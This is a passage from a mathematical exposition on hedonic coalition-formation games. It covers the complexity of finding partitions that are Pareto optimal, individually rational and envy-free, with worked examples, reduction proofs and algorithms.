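This inequality excludes the solution in which player 1 is "half" with each of three players who are apart from one another. That solution satisfies all the transitivity constraints, but it would make the left side of the inequality 1.5.

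For small games, going through every partition is simpler. A program that checks a million partitions per second can go through all 115,975 partitions of ten players in about a tenth of a second. It would need 23 minutes for the 1,382,958,545 partitions of fifteen players, and about 20 months for those of twenty.

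## Requiring that no player does worse than alone

Employees who can refuse a team assignment will not accept one that is worse for them than working alone. Their manager needs a partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational, meaning that every player's utility is at least 0. Under strict preferences, each requirement is easy to meet separately, since serial dictatorship finds a Pareto optimal partition and leaving everyone alone is individually rational. A partition that meets both always exists, but finding one is NP-hard.

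### Why such a partition always exists

Individual rationality is a threshold condition with a threshold of 0 for everyone, so the argument for threshold-fair partitions applies. If we start with every player alone and make Pareto improvements until none is left, no player's utility falls below 0, so the final partition is both individually rational and Pareto optimal.

Aziz et al. and Bullinger both give this argument, which works with or without zero valuations. In the three-player game with $v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 3$ and $v(2,3) = -7$, the process can go from $\{1\},\{2\},\{3\}$ to $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, where it stops. It cannot reach $\{1,2,3\}$, where players 2 and 3 would each get −4.

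The argument fails if the rules forbid leaving everyone alone. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026) shows that when the number of coalitions is restricted, even deciding whether an individually rational partition exists is NP-complete. This is true for symmetric valuations and for a limit as low as two coalitions.

With small whole-number valuations, the process doesn't take many steps. Each step raises the total utility by at least 1. The total starts at 0 and cannot exceed $n(n-1)V$, where $V$ is the largest valuation, so there are at most $n(n-1)V$ steps. For twenty employees who score one another from −10 to 10, the limit is $20 \times 19 \times 10 = 3{,}800$. The hard part is finding a partition that dominates the current one, or showing that none exists.

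### Two hardness proofs that use zeros

Aziz and colleagues proved that finding a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition is weakly NP-hard. They start from a list of nonzero integers $a_1,\dots,a_k$, some negative. Finding the largest selection that adds up to zero is NP-hard. The corresponding game has players $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and one player $z_i$ for each $a_i$.

| | of $x$ | of $y_1$ | of $y_2$ | of $z_i$ |
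|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$'s valuation | – | $k+1$ | $k+1$ | 1 |
| $y_1$'s valuation | 0 | – | 0 | $a_i$ |
| $y_2$'s valuation | 0 | 0 | – | $-a_i$ |
| $z_i$'s valuation | 0 | $-a_i$ | $a_i$ | 0 (other $z$ players) |

In an individually rational partition, everyone except $x$ gets exactly 0. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are apart, a player $z_i$ who is with $y_1$ gets $-a_i$, so she accepts only if $a_i$ is negative, but then $y_1$ loses from having her. So $y_1$ has no $z$ partners, and by the same reasoning neither does $y_2$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are together and the numbers $a_i$ of their $z$ partners sum to $s$, then $y_1$ gets $s$ and $y_2$ gets $-s$, so $s$ must be 0. Each of these $z$ players gets $-a_i + a_i = 0$.

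Since only $x$ can gain, a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition must give $x$ the most she can get in any individually rational partition. She needs to be with both $y$ players, who are worth more to her than all the $z$ players together, and with as many $z$ players as possible whose numbers add up to zero. With the numbers 5, −3, −2 and 4, she gets $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ from $y_1$, $y_2$ and the players for 5, −3 and −2. Adding the player for 4 would leave $y_2$ with −4. An algorithm that finds such a partition therefore also finds the largest selection of numbers that add up to zero.

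That problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and the game is far from symmetric, because $z_i$ and $y_1$ always have opposite feelings about each other. Bullinger's proof avoids both limitations by showing strong NP-hardness for symmetric games, even if all valuations are whole numbers no higher than 3. It reduces from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, as does the proof that checking Pareto optimality is hard. The game has one player for each element and five players $s_1,\dots,s_5$ for each subset $s$.

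| Pair | Valuation |
|---|---|
| $s_1$ and the player for an element of $s$ | 2 |
| $s_1$ and $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_3$, $s_2$ and $s_4$, $s_3$ and $s_5$, $s_4$ and $s_5$ | 3 |
| $s_2$ and $s_3$; any two element players | 0 |
| every other pair | −13 |

Every pair with a valuation of −13 includes a subset player, whose positive valuations add up to at most $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$. No such pair can therefore be together in an individually rational partition. This limits what each player can get:

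- An element player can be with only one $s_1$ player, so she gets at most 2.
- Player $s_1$ gets at most 6, either from the three element players for $s$ or from $s_2$ and $s_3$. She can't mix the two groups, because they value each other at −13.
- Each of $s_2,\dots,s_5$ gets at most 3, because her two possible partners worth 3 value each other at −13.

If the puzzle has a solution, everyone can reach her limit at once. For each chosen subset, we put $s_1$ with the subset's three element players and form the pairs $\{s_2,s_4\}$ and $\{s_3,s_5\}$. For each of the other subsets, we form $\{s_1,s_2,s_3\}$ and $\{s_4,s_5\}$. Conversely, if everyone reaches her limit, each element player is with exactly one $s_1$ player, who needs all three of her element players to get 6. The subsets of these $s_1$ players solve the puzzle.

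A partition that gives every player her limit dominates every individually rational partition that doesn't. An algorithm that finds Pareto optimal, individually rational partitions would therefore have to find such a partition if one exists, and so would solve the puzzle. If individual rationality isn't required, Bullinger's version of serial dictatorship quickly finds a Pareto optimal partition for the same game, because the game is symmetric.

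This implies Bullinger's result that finding a Pareto improvement is NP-hard. No valuation is above 3, so a series of improvements that starts with everyone alone ends after at most $3n(n-1)$ steps. If we could find each improvement quickly, we could solve the puzzle quickly too.

### Strict preferences do not help

Both constructions contain players who are indifferent to each other, but the problem is just as hard without them. In an aversion-to-enemies game, each player values every friend at 1 and every enemy at $-n$, where $n$ is the number of players. No valuation is zero, so preferences are strict. A player in a coalition with an enemy has at most $n-2$ friends there, so her utility is at most $(n-2) - n = -2$, less than the 0 she gets alone. A partition is therefore individually rational exactly when every coalition consists of mutual friends. Pagano and Schlenga prove this as a lemma,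 and *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) relies on the same fact.

Suppose that friendship is always mutual and that no four players are all friends with one another. Coalitions in an individually rational partition then have at most three members, and nobody gets more than 2. If the players can be split into triangles, meaning groups of three mutual friends, everyone gets 2. In any individually rational partition that is not such a split, someone is alone or in a pair and gets less than 2, so the split dominates it. Therefore, if a split into triangles exists, every Pareto optimal and individually rational partition is one. To find out whether one exists, we could run any algorithm that finds a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition and check whether every coalition has three members.

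*A note on triangle partitions* (Kloks, 2012) points out that deciding whether a split into triangles exists is NP-complete even if nobody has more than four friends. Such a game may contain four mutual friends, but we can remove them. Each of the four has at most one friend outside the group, so each needs at least one of the other three in her triangle. If three of them formed a triangle, the fourth would have nobody left from the group. They must therefore split into two pairs, and each pair needs an outside friend whom both members share. There is at most one way to do this. If there is none, no split exists. Otherwise, we remove the two triangles and repeat until no group of four mutual friends is left. A fast method for games without four mutual friends would therefore also solve all games in which nobody has more than four friends.

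Pagano and Schlenga state that the triangle problem is NP-complete even when the players form three sets with no friendships inside any set, so no four players are all friends with each other. They use this result to prove that maximizing Nash welfare is NP-hard, because a partition into triangles has a Nash welfare of 2 and every other individually rational partition has less. They prove the Pareto optimality result with the same game, but compare partitions by domination instead of Nash welfare.

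The problem is also strongly NP-hard for symmetric games in which every valuation is either 1 or −5, so the hardness does not depend on large numbers. This holds because, when no player has more than four friends, a valuation of −5 for enemies is enough to make any coalition containing one of their enemies unacceptable to a player.

A six-player game shows how the two requirements interact. The friendships are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6, and the players in every other pair value each other at −6.

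| Partition | Utilities of players 1 to 6 | Pareto optimal? | Individually rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3,4,5,6}, {1} | 0, −10, −10, 4, −10, −10 | yes | no |
| {2,3,4}, {5,6}, {1} | 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | no | yes |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | yes | yes |

Serial dictatorship produces the first partition if player 4 goes first. To get from the second partition to the third, player 4 has to join players 5 and 6, and player 1 has to take player 4's old place. Both moves have to happen together, because if only player 4 moves, players 2 and 3 lose a friend, and if only player 1 moves, she ends up with an enemy. In a larger game, an improvement may require many such moves at once.

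### Dictators who need consent

Aziz and colleagues' 2013 paper mentions a version of serial dictatorship that gives each dictator her best coalition among those acceptable to all their members. If preferences are strict in the stronger sense, where no player is indifferent between two coalitions, the resulting partition is always Pareto optimal and individually rational. Any partition that makes nobody worse off than this one must also be individually rational, so it must give the first dictator the same coalition, because no other acceptable coalition is as good for her. The same reasoning applies to each later dictator in turn.

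The procedure can fail without the stronger condition. In the six-player game, player 2 gets 2 from both $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, and each coalition is acceptable to all its members. If she goes first and picks $\{2,3,4\}$, the result is the second partition in the table, which is not Pareto optimal. Changing her valuation of player 4 to 1.01 would break the tie, but she would then always pick $\{2,3,4\}$. So a game with no zero valuations can still have the ties between coalitions that make the problem hard.

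Even without ties, a dictator's best acceptable coalition can be hard to find. In an aversion-to-enemies game, it is a largest group of mutual friends that includes her, and finding one is NP-hard in general. But if she has only four friends, there are just 16 groups to check.

Consent also gives players a reason to lie. Take a symmetric game with $v(1,2) = 1$, $v(2,3) = 2$ and $v(1,3) = -10$. If player 1 goes first, she takes player 2, who gets 1. But if player 2 falsely reports that she values player 1 at −1, player 1 must stay alone, and player 2 can pair with player 3 and get 2. In ordinary serial dictatorship, this lie would not help player 2, because player 1 would not need her consent.

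No other procedure avoids this problem entirely. Aziz and colleagues cite a theorem about marriage games, in which players from two groups form pairs across the groups or stay alone. When such games have at least four players, no procedure can always find a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition while ensuring that no player can gain by misreporting their preferences. We can represent these games with nonzero additive valuations by giving every unacceptable partner, including everyone in a player's own group, a very negative value. The theorem therefore also applies to additively separable games with strict preferences.

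### When everyone can have a top coalition

A perfect partition gives every player one of her top coalitions, so it is Pareto optimal, individually rational and envy-free. A polynomial-time algorithm tests whether one exists in any additively separable game. It puts players together if a chain of likings connects them. If any player is then with someone she dislikes, no perfect partition exists. The algorithm needs only two passes through the $n(n-1)$ valuations, one to find the likings and one to check for dislikes.

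Under strict preferences, a game passes only if the players fall into groups whose members all like one another and dislike everyone outside. Under weak preferences, a game can also pass when a player likes someone who is indifferent to her. For example, if player 1 values player 2 at 4, player 2 values player 3 at 1, and all other valuations are zero, then $\{1,2,3\}$ is perfect.

When a perfect partition exists, every Pareto optimal partition is perfect, because a perfect partition would dominate any that was not. Under strict preferences, serial dictatorship therefore finds a perfect partition if one exists, whatever the order of dictators. A manager who has already run the procedure can tell whether one exists by checking whether everyone got her highest possible utility.

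If the test fails, the game may still have a partition that meets all the requirements. In the six-player game, chains of friendships connect everyone, but players 1 and 4 are enemies, so no perfect partition exists. The partition $\{1,2,3\},\{4,5,6\}$ is still Pareto optimal, individually rational and envy-free.

### The preference refinement algorithm

In a 2013 paper, Aziz and colleagues introduced the preference refinement algorithm, which finds a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition by searching for perfect partitions of a series of modified games. It starts by treating each player as indifferent among all coalitions she finds acceptable, which makes the partition into single players perfect. It then restores the players' real preferences bit by bit, as long as a perfect partition still exists.

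In an additively separable game, we can describe this with thresholds. A player with threshold $t_i$ is satisfied with any coalition that gives her at least $t_i$. A perfect partition of the modified game is one that satisfies every player.

1. Set every player's threshold to 0.
2. Pick a player and a higher threshold for her, chosen from the utilities she could get in some coalition.
3. If some partition satisfies everyone, keep the new threshold. Otherwise, restore the old one and rule out the new threshold and all higher ones for that player.
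4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no threshold can rise. Return a partition that satisfies everyone.

The result is individually rational because no threshold is below 0. It is also Pareto optimal. If another partition dominated it, some player would get more there and everyone else would still be satisfied, so that player's threshold could have risen further.

In the three-player game, suppose player 1 goes first. A threshold of 6 is impossible, because she gets 6 only in $\{1,2,3\}$, where the others get −4. A threshold of 3 is possible. If player 2 goes next, her threshold can also rise to 3, but player 3's has to stay at 0, and the result is $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. If player 3 goes next instead, the result is $\{1,3\},\{2\}$.

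The method can also find partitions that ordinary serial dictatorship misses. Aziz and colleagues proved that if we raise thresholds by the smallest possible amount each time, some sequence of choices leads to any Pareto optimal and individually rational partition, or to one that gives each player the same utility as that partition. To save time, we can instead halve the range of possible thresholds at each attempt. With whole-number scores from −10 to 10, each of twenty employees can get a utility of at most 190, so eight attempts per employee are enough, or 160 in total.

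The method takes polynomial time if step 3 does. It does in roommate games, where players accept only coalitions of one or two, because fast matching algorithms can carry out the step. In additively separable games, the test for perfect partitions works only for the original preferences, where each player needs everyone she likes, which determines who has to be together. A player with a lower threshold needs only enough of the people she likes. For instance, with a threshold of 3, player 1 in the three-player game can be with player 2 or player 3, and the test doesn't determine which.

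A small change in the thresholds can make step 3 harder. In an aversion-to-enemies game, if everyone has a threshold of 1, nobody may be alone. Any larger group of mutual friends can split into pairs and triangles, so it is enough to look for a partition into pairs and triangles, and Pagano and Schlenga cite polynomial-time algorithms for this. If everyone has a threshold of 2 and there are no four mutual friends, every group must be a triangle, and deciding whether the players can be split this way is NP-complete.

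For games of moderate size, integer programming software can carry out step 3, but it is simpler to run the program for checking Pareto optimality on the partition in which every player is alone. The program's solution is always Pareto optimal, and here its constraints also guarantee every player a utility of at least 0, so one run solves the problem under both strict and weak preferences. If the software runs out of time, the best partition it has found is still individually rational but may not be Pareto optimal.

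## Requiring envy-freeness as well

A partition is envy-free if no player would rather take the place of someone in another coalition. A partition that is both Pareto optimal and individually rational always exists, though it may be hard to find, but some games with as few as three players have no partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free. Two-player games always have one, because neither of their two possible partitions can contain envy.

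### Two players who want the same companion

Players $a$ and $b$ each value $x$ at 1 and value each other at −6. The table covers four possibilities for $v_x(a)$ and $v_x(b)$, $x$'s valuations of $a$ and $b$. Each of the last four columns shows $x$'s utility and whether the partition is Pareto optimal.

| Partition | Utilities of $a$, $b$ | Envy of $a$ and $b$ | $x$ values them at 0, 0 | at 1, 1 | at −1, −1 | at 1, −1 |
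|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {x} | 0, 0 | none | 0, no | 0, no | 0, yes | 0, no |
| {a,x}, {b} | 1, 0 | $b$ envies $a$ | 0, yes | 1, yes | −1, yes | 1, yes |
| {b,x}, {a} | 0, 1 | $a$ envies $b$ | 0, yes | 1, yes | −1, yes | −1, yes |
| {a,b}, {x} | −6, −6 | both envy $x$ | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| {a,b,x} | −5, −5 | none | 0, no | 2, yes | −2, no | 0, no |

However $x$ values the others, the only envy-free partitions are the one with everyone alone and the one with everyone together. A solution therefore exists only if one of these two is Pareto optimal.

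- Everyone alone is Pareto optimal only if $x$ dislikes both $a$ and $b$. If $x$ values $a$ at 0 or more, $\{a,x\},\{b\}$ dominates it, and the same goes for $b$ and $\{b,x\},\{a\}$.
- Everyone together is Pareto optimal only if $x$ likes both. If $x$ values $b$ at 0 or less, sending $b$ away does not harm $x$, while $a$ goes from −5 to 1 and $b$ from −5 to 0.

So the game has a solution exactly when $x$ likes both players or dislikes both. The game in the last column has no solution even though no valuation is zero, so strict preferences do not guarantee one.

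When $x$ values both at zero, nobody objects to leaving either of the two envy-free partitions, but any nonzero number can change that. If we replace both zeros with 0.001, $x$ loses by any change from $\{a,b,x\}$, so this partition becomes Pareto optimal. If we replace them with −0.001, the partition into single players becomes Pareto optimal. Either change creates a solution that the real game doesn't have. A manager who replaces employees' zeros with small numbers to make the preferences strict can therefore get the wrong answer about whether a solution exists.

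A solution can also leave players worse off than they would be alone. When $x$ likes both $a$ and $b$, the only solution is $\{a,b,x\}$, where $a$ and $b$ get −5 each. They envy nobody, because nobody is alone in this partition.

### A disliked outsider

A symmetric game must have at least four players to have no partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free. Suppose there are three players. If at least two of the three pairs like each other, some player belongs to two such pairs and gets her highest utility only when all three players are together, so that partition is Pareto optimal and envy-free. If at most one pair like each other, putting them together and leaving everyone else alone gives every player her highest possible utility, so the partition is perfect and has both properties.

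One symmetric game without a solution has $v(1,2) = v(1,3) = 3$, $v(2,3) = -7$, and a player 4 whose valuation with everyone is −1. In any Pareto optimal partition, player 4 is alone, because separating her from any partners would make her and all of them better off. Players 1, 2 and 3 must then form one of the three Pareto optimal partitions of the game without player 4.

| Pareto optimal partition | Utilities of players 1 to 4 | Envy |
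|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 6, −4, −4, 0 | players 2 and 3 envy player 4 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 3, 3, 0, 0 | player 3 envies player 2 |
| {1,3}, {2}, {4} | 3, 0, 3, 0 | player 2 envies player 3 |

Each of them contains envy, so preferences that are both strict and symmetric do not guarantee a solution either. Without player 4, $\{1,2,3\}$ was envy-free only because nobody was alone.

The same trick of adding an outsider who dislikes everyone and whom everyone dislikes works in any game. She is alone in every Pareto optimal partition, so any player with negative utility envies her. The larger game therefore has a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition exactly when the original game has one that is also individually rational. Adding her keeps strict preferences strict and symmetric ones symmetric, provided that she assigns each player the same negative number that player assigns her.

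### Why deciding existence is so hard

Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$ because it amounts to deciding whether there exists an envy-free partition that no other partition dominates, and checking for envy takes only one comparison for each ordered pair of players.

The wording of this step in the published proof is too strong. It requires an envy-free partition that dominates every other partition, but an envy-free partition that no other partition dominates is enough. In the three-player game without the outsider, $\{1,2,3\}$ is a solution although it does not dominate $\{1,2\},\{3\}$.

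To show that the question is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, Aziz and colleagues start from the problem of dividing indivisible objects. Each recipient $i$ values each object $x$ at a number $w(i,x)$ and values a bundle at the sum of its objects' values. An allocation gives each recipient a bundle and may leave some objects out. It is envy-free if no recipient prefers another's bundle to her own. De Keijzer (2008), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, proved that deciding whether a Pareto optimal and envy-free allocation exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The result also appears in *On the complexity of efficiency and envy-freeness in fair division*, the 2009 paper that Aziz and colleagues cite. De Keijzer reduces from the problem of deciding, for a logical formula with two groups of variables, whether some setting of the first group makes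 the formula false for every setting of the second.

The reduction to hedonic games turns every recipient and every object into a player. Let $n$ be the number of players, and let $W$ be the sum of all absolute values $|w(i,x)|$.

- Recipient $i$ values object $x$ at $w(i,x)$.
- Objects value everyone at 0.
- Recipients value one another at $-Wn$.

The smallest interesting case is a game with two recipients, $a$ and $b$, and one indifferent object, $x$. Each recipient values $x$ at 1, so $W = 2$, $n = 3$ and $-Wn = -6$. Whichever recipient gets $x$, the other envies her. If there were a second object identical to $x$, each recipient could have one, and the resulting partition would be Pareto optimal and envy-free.

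In a 2010 workshop version, Aziz and colleagues briefly argued that the reduction works, but they left this argument out of later versions. They showed that recipients must be in different coalitions and described the rest as easy to see. The full argument is as follows, assuming that $W$ is positive.

1. No two recipients are together in a Pareto optimal partition. A recipient with another recipient beside her gets at most $W - Wn$, which is negative. If she leaves to be alone, she gains, the other recipients in the coalition gain, and the objects are indifferent.
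2. Each recipient's partners are therefore a bundle of objects, so the partition describes an allocation. Objects always get 0, so only recipients can gain or lose. If one partition dominates another, we can separate any recipients who are together in it and obtain an allocation that is better in the same sense. The partition is thus Pareto optimal exactly when the allocation is.
3. A recipient who takes another's place gets the other's bundle, so this envy is the same in both problems. Taking an object's place next to another recipient would give her negative utility. Taking the place of a left-out object would put her with other left-out objects, and she values none of these above 0, because otherwise giving her one would have been a Pareto improvement. Objects envy nobody.

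The game therefore has a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition exactly when the division problem has a Pareto optimal and envy-free allocation.

Bullinger and Gilboa (2025), in *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, proved that it is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to decide whether a game has a partition that loses no majority vote against any other. They write that the only hedonic-game problems previously known to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete concerned stability against groups of players, which overlooks the theorem above on envy-freeness.

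### Removing the zeros

The reduction relies on valuations of zero, so by itself it doesn't settle the question for strict preferences. Every object values everyone at zero, and recipients may value many objects at zero too. De Keijzer's related proof that checking whether an allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete includes an example with 10 recipients and 12 objects, in which only 26 of the 120 valuations are nonzero.

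No published theorem appears to cover strict preferences, but the question remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under them. To show this, we remove the zeros by splitting each object into two players whose effects on others cancel out. Replacing the zeros with small numbers doesn't work, because an object with preferences about who is with it can block a Pareto improvement, as $x$ did above.

The construction starts from any division problem with $m$ objects, and $W$ is now 1 plus the sum of all $|w(i,x)|$. The players are the recipients, a "bin" for objects that nobody gets, twins $x^+$ and $x^-$ for each object $x$, and an outsider.

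- Recipient $i$ values $x^+$ at $W$ and $x^-$ at $w(i,x) - W$, which is negative. Together the twins are worth $w(i,x)$ to her. The bin values them at $W$ and $-W$.
- Recipients and the bin value one another at $-(mW+1)$.
- Twins value each other at $2m$. They value each recipient and the bin at 1 and, for every other object $y$, they value $y^+$ at 1 and $y^-$ at −1.
- The outsider and everyone else value each other at −1.

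No valuation is zero. Now take any Pareto optimal and envy-free partition of this game.

1. The outsider is alone, so nobody else has negative utility. Recipients and the bin must therefore all be in different coalitions, because two of them together would each get at most $mW - (mW+1) = -1$.
2. Twins are together. Suppose $x^+$ and $x^-$ were apart. Each would get at most $m$, made up of 1 from a recipient or the bin and $m-1$ from other objects. If one of them had a partner, the other twin would envy that partner, whose place would give her at least $2m - (m-1) = m+1$. If both were alone, putting them together would be a Pareto improvement.
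3. Each pair of twins is with a recipient or the bin. Otherwise, moving the pair to the bin's coalition would give each twin 1 more and leave everyone else's utility unchanged.

The partition therefore corresponds to an allocation, with the unallocated objects in the bin's coalition. Each recipient gets the value of her bundle, each twin gets $2m+1$, and the bin and the outsider get 0. A Pareto improvement on the allocation would give a partition that dominates this one, and a recipient who preferred another's bundle would also envy that recipient in the partition, so the allocation must be Pareto optimal and envy-free.

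Conversely, take the partition that describes a Pareto optimal and envy-free allocation. No recipient has negative utility, because otherwise leaving out her whole bundle would be an improvement. If another partition dominated this one, we could assume that the outsider is alone in it. The recipients and the bin would again all be in different coalitions, and twins could get utility $2m+1$ only by sharing a coalition with each other and exactly one recipient or the bin. The dominating partition would therefore also describe an allocation, and that allocation would be better than the original, contradicting Pareto optimality.

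The partition is also envy-free:

- Recipients do not envy one another, because they compare the same bundles as in the division problem.
- No recipient wants the bin's place, because she values no left-out object above 0. The bin gets 0 from any bundle.
- Anyone among the recipients and the bin who took a twin's place would be with another of them and have negative utility.
- A twin would get at most $m$ in another coalition.
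- Nobody envies the outsider, because nobody has negative utility, and the outsider dislikes everyone.

For two recipients who each value a single object at 1, the construction gives a game with six players, where $m = 1$ and $W = 3$. If player $a$ is with both twins, she gets $3 - 2 = 1$, and $b$ envies her. She could get 3 by being with only $x^+$, but then $x^-$ would envy her for being with $x^+$.

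Checking whether a given partition is both Pareto optimal and envy-free is also hard under strict preferences. The partition that puts all players in one coalition is always envy-free, and checking whether it is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete even when no valuation is zero.

### Symmetric preferences

The game with twins isn't symmetric, since $x^-$ likes recipients who dislike her. For symmetric preferences, the question is NP-hard, whether or not players may value each other at zero. The proof reduces from the problem of splitting players into triangles of mutual friends, which is NP-complete even when no four players are all friends with one another.

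The construction gives each of these original players two followers, who are friends only with her, and adds an outsider with no friends. The resulting aversion-to-enemies game, with valuations of 1 for friends and $-n$ for enemies, has strict and symmetric preferences. The four-player game above has the same structure, with player 1 as the only original player, players 2 and 3 as her followers and player 4 as the outsider.

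In a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition, the outsider ensures that nobody has negative utility, so every coalition consists of mutual friends. This leaves four possibilities for each original player.

- If she is alone, her followers are alone too, and pairing her with one of them would be a Pareto improvement.
- If she is with a follower, they have no other partners, and her other follower envies the first.
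- If she is with just one other original player, both her followers envy that player.
- If she is in a triangle with two other original players, her followers are alone but feel no envy, because taking a place next to her would also put them next to an enemy.

So every original player must be in a triangle. Conversely, if the original players can be split into triangles, we use that split and leave each follower and the outsider alone. Each original player then gets 2, the most she can get in any individually rational partition, and would gain nothing by taking a place in another triangle. A follower could gain only by pairing with her original player, who would then drop from 2 to 1. The partition is therefore Pareto optimal and envy-free, so a fast way to decide whether such a partition exists would also solve the triangle problem.

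The symmetric case is thus NP-hard and in $\Sigma_2^p$. Whether it is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete appears to be open.

### Searching for a solution

A single run of a solver is generally not enough to answer a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete question, but a program can call the solver repeatedly. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations under Dichotomous Preferences using SAT*, do this for hedonic games in which each player is either happy or unhappy with a coalition. They proved that deciding whether a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete in these games too. Their algorithm finds an envy-free partition that no other envy-free partition dominates, then looks for any partition, envy-free or not, that dominates it. If there is one, the algorithm uses it to narrow the search and tries again.

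Conati and colleagues leave additive valuations to future work, but the same idea works with integer programming. As in the program for checking Pareto optimality, let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if players $i$ and $j$ are together and 0 otherwise. The following constraints rule out envy:

$$\sum_{k \ne i,j} v_i(k)\,t_{jk} \;\le\; \sum_{k \ne i} v_i(k)\,t_{ik} + |v_i(j)|\,t_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

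The left side is the utility $i$ would get in $j$'s place, and the first sum on the right is her current utility. The last term makes the constraint hold automatically if the two players are already in the same coalition. If all valuations are whole numbers, the search goes as follows.

1. Find an envy-free partition $\pi$ with the largest total utility among those that meet all the conditions added so far. If there is none, the game has no solution.
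2. Run the exact test for Pareto optimality on $\pi$. If it passes, return $\pi$.
3. Otherwise, the test produces a partition $\rho$ that dominates $\pi$. Add the condition that at least one player must get more than in $\rho$, and go back to step 1.

We express the new condition in the program by adding a 0–1 variable for each player and requiring at least one of these variables to be 1. If a player's variable is 1, her utility must be at least 1 higher than in $\rho$.

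The new condition never excludes a solution. Suppose a Pareto optimal and envy-free partition met all the earlier conditions but gave nobody more than $\rho$ does. It would have to give everyone the same as $\rho$, since otherwise $\rho$ would dominate it. Its total would then be larger than that of $\pi$, so step 1 would not have chosen $\pi$. The search ends because each new condition excludes at least the current $\pi$, but the search can take very many rounds in the worst case.

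In the four-player game, only the partition into single players and the coalition of all players are envy-free. The search first tries the partition into single players, which has a total utility of 0. The test finds a partition that dominates it, such as $\{1,2\},\{3\},\{4\}$, with utilities $(3,3,0,0)$. The next candidate must give at least one player more than this partition does, which leaves only the coalition of all four, where player 1 gets 5. The partition $\{1,2,3\},\{4\}$ dominates that coalition, so any further candidate must also give at least one player more than $\{1,2,3\},\{4\}$ does. No envy-free partition meets both conditions, so the search shows after two rounds that the game has no solution.

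Conati and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how such a search might scale, although happy-or-unhappy preferences are simpler than additive ones. They generated random games in which each player listed several combinations of three or four conditions, each requiring another player to be present or absent. When half the conditions required a player to be absent, the algorithm solved all 100 games with 100 players, in about 17 seconds on average. When only a quarter did, it solved all 100 games with 50 players, but only 7 of the 100 games with 100 players within the 30-minute limit. Nearly all the games it solved had a solution, so these experiments give little indication of how long it takes to show that a game has none.

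## Games with guaranteed solutions, and weaker forms of envy

Some games have no partition that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free, but certain restrictions on the valuations guarantee one. The simplest restriction is that no valuation is negative. The coalition of all players is then perfect, and there is no other coalition to envy.

When players dislike some of the others, whether a solution is guaranteed depends on the relative strength of their likes and dislikes. In *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games*, Barrot and Yokoo studied games where players prioritize being with people they like and games where they prioritize avoiding people they dislike.

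### When friends come first

For a set $X$ of players that includes $i$, let $ch(i,X)$ be the best coalition $i$ could form from members of $X$. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Aziz and Brandl, 2012) defines a game as top responsive if three conditions hold for every player $i$ and all sets $X$ and $Y$ that include $i$.

1. There is only one best coalition in $X$.
2. If she prefers $ch(i,X)$ to $ch(i,Y)$, she prefers $X$ to $Y$.
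3. If $ch(i,X) = ch(i,Y)$ and $X$ is a proper subset of $Y$, she prefers $X$ to $Y$.

In an additively separable game, condition 1 holds only under strict preferences, and $ch(i,X)$ then consists of $i$ and the members of $X$ that $i$ likes. Strict preferences also imply condition 3, because $i$ dislikes all the extra members of $Y$.

Condition 2 is much stricter. It requires a gain in friends to outweigh any number of enemies, so the smallest gap between two different totals of a player's positive valuations must exceed the sum of all her dislikes. Appreciation-of-friends games, with $n$ for a friend and −1 for an enemy, meet this condition because the gap is $n$ and the dislikes add up to at most $n-1$. An employee who gives 10 to everyone she likes and −1 to everyone she dislikes also meets it if she dislikes at most nine people. But if she gives 10 to one colleague and 9 to another, the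 gap shrinks to 1, and a single −1 violates the condition.

### The Extended Top Covering Algorithm

Barrot and Yokoo proved that every top responsive game has a partition that is Pareto optimal, envy-free and individually stable, and their algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Individual stability means that no player would be better off alone, or in another coalition they could join without harming its members. One player reaches another if a chain of available players, each liking the next, leads from the first to the second.

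1. Pick an available player who reaches the fewest others, and put her in a coalition with everyone she reaches.
2. If this coalition has at least two members, look for an available player outside it who likes a member. Add her and everyone she reaches, and repeat until there is no such player.
3. Close the coalition. If anyone is still available, go back to step 1.

The older Top Covering Algorithm lacks step 2. A three-player game shows why the step matters. Player 1 likes only player 2, and players 2 and 3 like only each other. Each player values a friend at 3 and an enemy at −1. The game has three Pareto optimal partitions.

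| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| {1}, {2,3} | 0 | 3 | 3 | player 1 envies player 3 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 | −1 | 0 | player 2 envies player 3, who envies player 1 |

Players 2 and 3 reach only each other, while player 1 reaches both. The algorithm therefore starts with $\{2,3\}$. The older version would stop there and leave player 1 alone, but step 2 adds her because she likes player 2. Serial dictatorship cannot find $\{1,2,3\}$, because every player's top coalition is a pair.

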